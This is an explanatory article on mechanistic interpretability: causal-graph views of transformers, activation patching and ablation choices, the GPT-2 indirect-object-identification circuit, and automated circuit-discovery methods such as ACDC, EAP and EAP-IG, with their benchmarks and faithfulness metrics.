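# Inspecting and editing the causal structure that neural networks learn

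## A neural network as a causal graph

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters gradually until the function's outputs fit the training examples, and nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure from the network's internal parts. One of their main tools is a directed graph, in which nodes represent parts of the network and arrows, or edges, represent the direct influence of one part on another. Researchers use these graphs to explain why a network produced an output and to change its behaviour by cutting or altering pieces of the graph.

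The graph is causal in a technical sense. A structural causal model is a set of variables, most of which are computed by functions from other variables, called their parents. A few variables have no parents and represent outside conditions. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) apply this definition to a network in *The Hydra Effect*. The input text supplies the outside conditions, the numbers inside the network are the remaining variables, and the network's arithmetic provides the functions. An epidemiologist has to infer a causal graph from incomplete data and can seldom run the experiment that would settle it. By contrast, a researcher studying a network knows every function exactly and can read every variable or set it to any value, as often as needed. However, the meanings of the variables are not given, and there are far too many variables to examine one by one.

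### From transformer to graph

Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is the field's standard example, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP block. An attention head moves information between token positions by assigning weights to the current and earlier positions and copying a weighted mixture of information from them to the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a bank of neurons, simple units that each output one number. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a score that is higher when the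 token is more likely to come next.

The way these parts connect is what makes the graph possible. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it:

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $z^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the summed output of that layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ the output of its MLP block. This running sum is the residual stream, and the habit of treating it as the backbone of the model goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the field's vocabulary, components "write" to the stream by adding their output and "read" from it by taking the sum as input. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the original token vector plus the output of every component in layers 1 to 8, each as a separate term that a researcher can remove or exchange. So there is an edge from every writer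 to every later reader, including pairs with many layers between them. The nonlinear steps, such as the weighing of positions in a head or the neurons of an MLP block, stay inside the nodes, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out.

### Interventions and activation patching

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, ignores whatever its parents would have produced, and lets everything downstream recompute. The standard notation is $do(Z = z')$. If $Y$ is the output of interest and $x$ the input, the total effect of the intervention is

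$$Y(x \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(x).$$

In activation patching, the value $z'$ comes from a run of the same model on a different input. As an invented example, a small network has two attention heads, A and B, and one MLP block, C. Head A writes 1 if the prompt contains "Eiffel" and 0 if not; head B does the same for "Tower". Block C reads both heads and writes 6 if both wrote 1, otherwise 0. The logit for "Paris" is twice A's value plus C's value, and the logit for "Rome" is always 4. The measure is the logit difference, Paris minus Rome.

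*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs, which go as follows in the invented network.

1. Clean run. On "The Eiffel Tower is in", A and B write 1, C writes 6, and the difference is 2 + 6 − 4 = 4. The network answers Paris. The researcher records the value of every node.
2. Corrupted run. On "The Roman Forum is in", all three nodes write 0 and the difference is −4. The network answers Rome.
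3. Patched run. The network processes the Forum prompt again, but the researcher replaces A's value with the recorded 1. B still writes 0, so C still writes 0, and the difference is 2 − 4 = −2.

To make results comparable, Zhang and Nanda divide the change from the corrupted run by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Here that gives (−2 + 4) / 8 = 0.25, where 0 is the corrupted level and 1 is full recovery.

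The experiment also works in reverse, with a value from the Forum prompt going into a run on the Tower prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that putting a clean value into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether a node is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas putting a corrupted value into the clean run ("noising") tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They illustrate this with AND and OR gates. In the invented network, C acts as an AND gate when its rule is "both heads" and as an OR gate if the rule changes to "either head". The table gives the score after each patch, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

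| Patched node | C needs both heads: clean value into corrupted run | C needs both heads: corrupted value into clean run | C needs either head: clean value into corrupted run | C needs either head: corrupted value into clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When C requires both heads, restoring B recovers none of the effect, but corrupting it removes three quarters. When either head is enough, restoring B recovers three quarters of the effect, but corrupting it removes none. A researcher who patched in only one direction would therefore miss B in one of the two networks.

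Real transformers contain the "either" arrangement. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They found that a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, while later MLP blocks that normally lower the favoured answer's logit did so less. In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Because of this effect, called self-repair, a component can matter a good deal in the intact model and look unimportant under ablation.

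Patching can also act on one edge at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching, which sends the replaced value only to chosen downstream components and the original value to the rest. In the network where C needs both heads, corrupting only the value C receives from A lowers the difference on the Tower prompt by 6, from 4 to −2. Corrupting only the value the output receives directly from A lowers it by 2. Patching the whole node had lowered the difference by 8, but didn't show that most of this effect passes through C.

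### What to put in a removed part's place

Ablation means replacing a value to see what depends on it. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list the three usual replacements for a component's activation $f(x)$: zero, the average of $f$ over a dataset, and the value $f(\tilde{x})$ on another input $\tilde{x}$. Activation patching uses the third, which is called interchange ablation.

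Setting a node to zero can give a misleading picture of what it does. Suppose the invented network has a further node, D, which writes 5 on every prompt, and that C instead writes 6 when A + B + D reaches 7. On the prompts above, the network behaves exactly as it did when C needed both heads. Setting D to zero on the Tower prompt stops C from writing 6, and the difference drops from 4 to −2. D then appears to help locate the Eiffel Tower, though its value is the same on every prompt. Replacing D with its average, or with its value on the Forum prompt, changes nothing, because both are 5. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because later nodes may rely on a component's average value as a constant, and zero is arbitrary.

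An average can also be a value that the node never takes, such as 0.5 for A when half the prompts contain "Eiffel". In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) preferred interchange ablation for this kind of reason, since its replacements are values that the model does produce. But interchange ablation can only trace the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds the nodes that distinguish the two politicians but misses any node that represents that the answer should be a country.

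The choice of replacement value affects how much damage an ablation appears to do. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that replacing a component's value deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. The replacement may also "spoof" later components by feeding them a value that suggests a different input or fits no input at all. To reduce this second effect, they search for the constant that increases the model's loss least. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, the loss under this best constant was, for the median component, 11.1% of the loss under zeroing, 33.0% of the loss under averaging, and 88.9% of the loss under interchange with a closely matched prompt. This implies that most of the loss under zeroing on this task came from spoofing. Zeroing can still work better than interchange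 in other cases. Conmy and colleagues tested an automated search on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs with a tool called Tracr, and the search recovered the true graph perfectly with zeros but did poorly with interchange ablation.

### Circuits and how to judge them

A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges said to carry out one behaviour. To test such a claim, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and run what is left. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

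- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model does.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains all the nodes that the model uses for the task.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no nodes that are irrelevant to the task.

A faithful circuit can be incomplete. In the invented network where C needs only one of the two heads, suppose the proposed circuit is A and C. Ablating B with its value from the Forum prompt leaves the difference at 4, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. Corrupting A as well lowers the circuit's difference to −4, but the full network with only A corrupted still has a difference of 2 and answers Paris. The circuit is incomplete because it omits B, which C can use in place of A.

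Tests of this sort soon require a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each added edge. Senthil Kumar (2026) points out in *Circuit Condensation* that a computer can go through all 8,192 subsets of a 13-edge circuit, but not the $2^{400}$ subsets of a 400-edge one. Minimality has also proved hard to meet. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compared the effect of knocking out each edge of several known circuits with that of knocking out reference edges. Only the Tracr circuits and one for induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text) passed. In a circuit for completing Python documentation, fewer than half the edges had effects that stood out from those of the reference edges.

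### Features as nodes

Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are convenient nodes because they are already parts of the architecture, but a single one often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. It gives each concept a direction in its internal activity, called a feature, and lets the directions overlap, which can work as long as only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these features. In the form that Cirillo and colleagues describe, it turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the original as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}h + b_{dec}$. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$, which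 favours an accurate copy and pushes most entries of $h$ to zero or close to it. Each entry is then a candidate feature and can serve as a node. (Related networks called transcoders imitate a layer's computation instead of copying its activity.) *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced GPT-4's own activity with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. Some graphs put the difference between the copy and the original into "error nodes", which keep the sums correct but leave that difference unexplained.

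### One model, many graphs

A transformer has no single correct graph, even after the researcher has chosen heads and MLP blocks as nodes. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes whose outputs later nodes can read: the token embedding (the initial vector), 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. The model's output reads all 157. Each MLP block reads everything before it, which gives 13 edges in the first layer, 26 in the second and so on up to 156, for a total of 1,014. The number of edges into attention depends on how the researcher counts its inputs. If the twelve heads of a layer share one input, there are 1 + 14 + … + 144 = 870 such edges. If each head has its own, there are twelve times as many. A head uses its input in three ways: as a query and a key, which together determine where it attends, and as a value, which determines what it copies. Counting these separately triples that number.

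| Inputs to attention | Edges into attention | Edges into MLP blocks | Edges into the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 870 | 1,014 | 157 | 2,041 |
| One per head | 10,440 | 1,014 | 157 | 11,611 |
| Query, key and value per head | 31,320 | 1,014 | 157 | 32,491 |

All three totals are in use. Senthil Kumar uses 2,041 edges, *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) uses 11,611, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) uses 32,491, which Conmy and colleagues round to 32,000. Papers do not always state their convention. *MechRL* (2026) lists only heads and MLP layers as nodes but gives roughly 32,000 edges, a figure that requires counting queries, keys and values separately. If every token position gets its own copy of each node, the number rises to about 590,000 for short name-completion prompts, according to *Position-aware Automatic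 Circuit Discovery* (2025). A claim that a circuit uses 1% of a model's edges therefore means little unless the reader knows which edges were counted.

The size of the nodes also affects the findings. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, on six tasks in five models. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit consisted of nodes that recurred in at least half of the prompts. With individual neurons as nodes, the median was 3.9%. However, the coarse circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since removing one task's circuit hurt another task about as much as removing that other task's own circuit. The neuron circuits were much more specific.

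### Causes in the network and causes in the world

"Causal structure" can also mean what a network has learned about causes in the world. A language model may well complete a sentence about smoking and lung cancer correctly, and one can ask whether it represents smoking as a cause of the cancer. The graphs described here do not answer that question, because they represent the causal structure of the network's computation. An edge from head A to block C records that changing A's output changes C's input, whatever the text is about. McGrath and colleagues explicitly do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally, and they regard the extent to which this happens as poorly understood.

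### What alignment researchers hope to gain

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, hope to use such graphs in three ways. The first is to see the reasons for an output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity or merely on the mention of a particular demographic group, and the two can look alike from the outside. A refusal that depends on toxicity is much more likely to carry over safely to new requests.

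Researchers also hope to remove unwanted reasons for a model's behaviour. If a harmful behaviour depends on a few edges, cutting them might stop it without changing the rest of the model. Circuit research usually looks for a set of edges that forms a sufficient route from input to output for a behaviour, but Li, Davies and Nadeau point out that stopping the behaviour requires a different set, which cuts every such route.

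The last hope is to inspect a model for dangerous reasoning, find none, and have grounds to believe that none is there. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for such reasoning as one of the field's goals, and say the field is still far from achieving most of them. This hope depends on completeness more than the others do. In the network where C needs either head, someone who had found only A and C would expect cutting A to remove the answer "Paris", but B would preserve it.

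## Finding the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete a name

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the correct name, in this case "Mary". GPT-2 small does this reliably, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how 26 of its attention heads contribute. To their knowledge, this was the largest explanation yet of a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Later researchers tested automated search methods by comparing their results with the circuit these heads form, so gaps in the circuit have affected how they judged those methods.

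### The task and its measure

The subject, John, gives the drink and appears twice, while the indirect object, Mary, receives it and appears once. One simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (the indirect object) minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. This measure compares only the two names. The right name's average probability among all words in the vocabulary was only 49%, since the sentence can also continue with something other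 than a name.

To knock out a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output over prompts that had the same template but three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats in these prompts, so the average preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice in the original prompt. A circuit tested this way has to select the correct name, but the averaged outputs already provide the information that a name should come next.

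### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. The table lists the seven groups of heads they found. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from 0.

| Group | Heads | Position and main target of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | record at "went" that "John" came before it |
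| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | give the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the last token to the second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
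| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from the last token to "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | from the last token to "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | from the last token to various names | mostly take over if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles varies in strength. To test whether name movers copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed single names through the matrix that determines a head's output. For name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Their explanation for negative name movers, that these heads limit the penalty for confident mistakes, is only a guess.

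For the S-inhibition heads they ran a more searching experiment. These heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on the name itself or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues therefore took the heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the original run. When the altered sentence had the two names in swapped positions but still repeated "John", the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. When it had random names in the original positions, the difference fell only to 2.45. The heads thus use both signals, but mainly the position. Wang and colleagues summarised six such experiments as

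$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 for a random name. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference.

The circuit contains no MLP blocks, though Wang and colleagues left them running throughout. Removing any single block other than the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first reduced the difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore explain how information moves between words, but not how the model processes it at each word.

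### How the circuit did on its own tests

With every other head knocked out, the circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which gives the often-quoted faithfulness of 87%. This number alone is weak evidence that the circuit is right, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference.

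The difference between the two circuits showed up in the completeness test. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ a set of heads from the circuit, the incompleteness score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

The incompleteness score should be small for every set $K$ of removed heads, since a complete circuit responds to damage as the full model does. Wang and colleagues couldn't try every set, so they tested a sample. When they removed random sets or a whole group at once, the 26-head circuit had low scores and the 13-head circuit did not. They then built sets greedily, repeatedly drawing ten random heads and adding the one that raised the score most. On these sets, both circuits failed about equally badly. The worst score for the 26-head circuit was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The damaging sets mixed heads from several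 groups (one consisted of 2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7), and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

The circuit did better on the minimality test, though the threshold was low. For every head, there was some set of other heads whose removal meant that removing that head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Two of the backup heads barely passed. With many other heads already gone, removing them lowered the difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

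### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the patching. It takes a set of prompts, a corrupted counterpart for each, and a threshold $\tau$.

1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current circuit $H$, and order the nodes from output to input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one. Replace the edge's value with its value on the corrupted prompt and run the model.
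3. Compare the output with that of the full model. If the mismatch has grown by less than $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move on to the next node, and stop after the last one.

The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $H_{new}$ is the circuit without the edge, the rule for deletion is

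$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{new}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

A greedy search like this can miss half of a redundant mechanism. In the invented network where C needs only one of the two heads, suppose that ACDC tests the edge from B to C first. Removing it doesn't change the output, because A is still connected to C, so ACDC removes the edge. It then keeps the edge from A to C, because removing that one too would change the output. If ACDC had tested A's edge first, it would have kept B's instead. Conmy and colleagues noticed in one of their experiments that the order of testing affected the result.

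On 50 name-completion prompts from a single template, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. It left out the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, it returned a circuit of 443 edges that included them and several heads Wang and colleagues had not listed. Conmy and colleagues also scored how well the search separated edges inside the hand-found circuit from those outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.87 when the search used KL divergence as its metric and 0.59 when it used logit difference. A search that maximises the logit difference can remove heads that lower it, leaving a circuit with a larger logit difference than the full model's.

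ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge. The nine-head run, which merged queries, keys and values, took 8 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Runs that separated them and kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. In 2026, Senthil Kumar had enough computing power to run ACDC on only 8 of 32 combinations of task and model, with models of up to 4 billion parameters. Faster methods have largely replaced ACDC, though it is still used as a point of comparison.

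### Edge attribution patching: estimating all edges at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. A gradient tells how fast the metric $L$ changes when an edge's value changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full change from the clean value $e_{clean}$ to the corrupted value $e_{corr}$ gives a first-order approximation of the effect of patching:

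$$L(x_{clean} \mid do(E = e_{corr})) - L(x_{clean}) \approx (e_{corr} - e_{clean})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{clean}}.$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives the values, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), then ranks the edges by the size of this estimate and keeps the top $k$. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) chose $k$ by binary search for the smallest set that reaches a target performance. KL divergence can't serve as the metric because it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been changed, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

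Syed and colleagues found that EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. On a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates agreed only weakly with the results of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$), so accurate estimates do not explain why EAP did well. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the result further, and Syed and colleagues recommended combining the two methods.

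### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient is misleading where the network's response has levelled off, or saturated. Suppose block C in the invented network writes $6 \times \min(A + B, 1)$. For heads that write 0 or 1, this is the same "either head" rule as before. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, $A + B = 2$, which is above 1, where C stops responding. A slight change in A or B doesn't change C, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives both inputs a score of zero. A circuit built from these scores would include C but leave out A and B, which drive it.

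*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a remedy, EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. Instead of taking the gradient only at the clean prompt, it averages gradients at $m$ points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one:

$$(e_{corr} - e_{clean})^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial L}{\partial e} \right|_{x_{corr} + \frac{k}{m}(x_{clean} - x_{corr})}$$

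where $x$ now stands for the vectors that represent the input tokens. With $m = 1$ this is ordinary EAP. In the invented network with $m = 5$, C is still responding at the first two points and has saturated at the other three. Each of its inputs gets a score of $-6 \times 2/5 = -2.4$.

| Edge | Change in logit difference when only this edge is patched | EAP | EAP-IG with five points |
|---|---|---|---|
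| C to output | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| A to output | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| A to C | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |

EAP matches single-edge patching perfectly in this table but misses both inputs, while EAP-IG finds both even though it doesn't match. This can also happen in real models. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that EAP-IG scores approximate true patching effects poorly, although the resulting circuits are highly faithful. Two points were too few on one of the paper's three test tasks, but any number above two gave similar results on all three. The paper uses five, which makes EAP-IG five times as slow as EAP, though it still takes very little compute.

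The path between the two inputs can run through saturated regions, and a 2025 variant called EAP-GP is designed to avoid them. But it did not outperform EAP-IG when Senthil Kumar compared the methods on four tasks and eight models. At comparable accuracy, EAP-GP circuits had on average about 1.3 times as many edges as EAP-IG circuits, and EAP circuits had about 2.3 times as many.

### Learned edge masks

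Attribution scores each edge on its own. A learned mask lets edges compete. Every edge from a writer $w$ to a reader $r$ gets an adjustable number $z_{wr}$ between 0 and 1, and the reader receives a blend of the clean value $a_w$ and the corrupted value $\tilde{a}_w$:

$$x_r = \sum_{w} \left[ z_{wr}\, a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\, \tilde{a}_w \right].$$

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimise the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty on the sum of the $z$ values. The researcher then rounds each $z$ to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an early method of this type, Subnetwork Probing, which masks nodes. Bhaskar and colleagues' edge pruning (2024) and Li and Janson's Uniform Gradient Sampling mask edges.

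Masks require a training run for each task and a lot of memory. They are also flexible enough to find circuits that don't exist. As a control, Conmy and colleagues searched a small network whose weights they had scrambled. Subnetwork Probing still found subgraphs that reduced the KL divergence when it used zero ablation and, to some extent, when it used interchange ablation.

### Comparing the methods

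Until 2025, most papers compared methods by their overlap with hand-found circuits, which is a poor standard when the hand-found circuit is incomplete. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a benchmark that needs no answer key. It covers name completion, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each method must supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ taken from a network $N$ is

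$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Two scores summarise the curve of $f$ against the proportion $k$ of edges kept:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best. CMD is the relevant score for explaining the model, because leaving out parts like the negative name movers can raise a circuit's CPR. The table gives CMD on name completion for GPT-2 small and for Qwen-2.5, a newer model with 0.5 billion parameters.

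| Method | Cost | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | none | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | one forward pass per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | two forward passes, one backward | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | about five times EAP | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | about five times EAP for every layer | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling | a training run, too much memory for the larger models | 0.03 | 0.03 |

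On GPT-2, the methods now score about the same on the task that started this line of research. Across all tasks and models, Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG over inputs did best on average. They attribute the poor result of exact patching on Qwen partly to the compute it requires, which forced them to use fewer prompts, and partly to the possibility that patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many at once. A weakness of both scores is that $k$ runs on a linear scale, so circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges, the only ones a person could hope to read, occupy only a tenth of the range.

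A competition on the same benchmark later in 2025 brought modest gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team averaged the scores of three EAP variants with those of edge pruning, started from EAP-IG scores to save time. On GPT-2 name completion this raised CPR from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43, but the team tested it only on the two smallest models. Another team resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign from sample to sample. It then chose among the remaining edges by integer programming, a method for optimising yes-or-no choices, and lowered CMD on GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.02. But on multiple-choice questions in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for plain EAP-IG. EAP-IG remained the main baseline in Senthil Kumar's 2026 comparison.

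None of these methods shows what a head does. An automated search of the unmodified model found a name-completion circuit with 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role. Senthil Kumar used this circuit as a comparison for circuits made smaller by retraining.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

The 87% for the hand-found circuit comes from one particular test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated it with small changes:

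- Ablating edges instead of whole nodes raised the score substantially. With edges at the specific token positions that Wang and colleagues had named, which is the closest match to their actual claim, the median was well over 100%.
- Using values from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average lowered it.
- Ignoring token positions lowered it as well.
- Taking the average over more prompts raised it.

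The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging or the dividing comes first. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, which gives 3/3, or 100%. Dividing first gives 200% and 80%, which average to 140%. Dividing first also produced much higher scores on the real circuit.

Some of these choices have a right answer. If someone proposes a set of edges, the test should ablate edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that, on a token-copying task, keeping all of a node's outgoing edges instead of only the selected ones inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

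The replacement value partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on one of the compiled Tracr transformers on which ACDC had seemed to fail with interchange ablation. The program calculates what share of the letters so far are "x", and one of its edges carries only the positions of the letters. Because positions are the same in every prompt, the circuit needs this edge under zero ablation but not under interchange ablation. Conmy and colleagues had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one for both. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for interchange ablation instead, ACDC and two rival methods, adapted to work on edges, all recovered it perfectly. Similarly, for name completion, they recommend zero ablation when a researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all.

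### Where the published circuit fails

A circuit can also match the model on average while making large errors on single prompts, if it overshoots on some and falls short on others. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score varied widely across prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The score was systematically higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence than when the indirect object's did.

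Wang and colleagues used their account to predict when GPT-2 would make mistakes. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the words that introduce the two names and the sentence in which John hands something over. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The prediction was correct, but the circuit doesn't fully explain the errors. On these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary". The sentences Wang and colleagues used to work out these heads' roles had no second "Mary".

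The circuit can also fail systematically on benign prompts, according to a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that Bayat Makou and colleagues cite. They also cite 2026 work by Franco and colleagues, who traced circuits for individual name-completion prompts and found that the circuits fell into several families.

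## Repeated searches that return different circuits

A second search on the same model and task often returns a different circuit that works just as well, so a circuit found by one search does not necessarily show how the model does the task. The model may have several mechanisms, or it may have one mechanism that a graph can represent in many ways. The chosen edges may also perform the task only because the search has switched off everything else.

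### Two paths to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a very small network. The input X is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Nodes A and B both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit can contain A, B, both or neither. To test a circuit, the researcher sets the nodes outside it to 0 and compares its output with the network's. The table gives the share of inputs on which the two outputs differ, first in an ordinary run and then with one node held at a fixed value. If that node is outside the circuit, it takes the fixed value in the network but stays at 0 when the circuit is run.

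| Circuit | Ordinary run | A held at 1 | A held at 0 | B held at 1 | B held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | $p$ | 1 | $p$ | 1 | $p$ |
| A only | 0 | 0 | $p$ | $1-p$ | 0 |
| B only | 0 | $1-p$ | 0 | 0 | $p$ |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual test of faithfulness is the ordinary run, which rules out only the empty circuit. A and B then tie for the smallest faithful circuit. No rule that treats the two nodes alike can break this tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

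Interventions on single nodes do distinguish the circuits. When A is held at 0, the network still outputs X through B, but the circuit that contains only A outputs 0. When B is held at 1, the network always outputs 1, but the A-only circuit still outputs X. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in every column.

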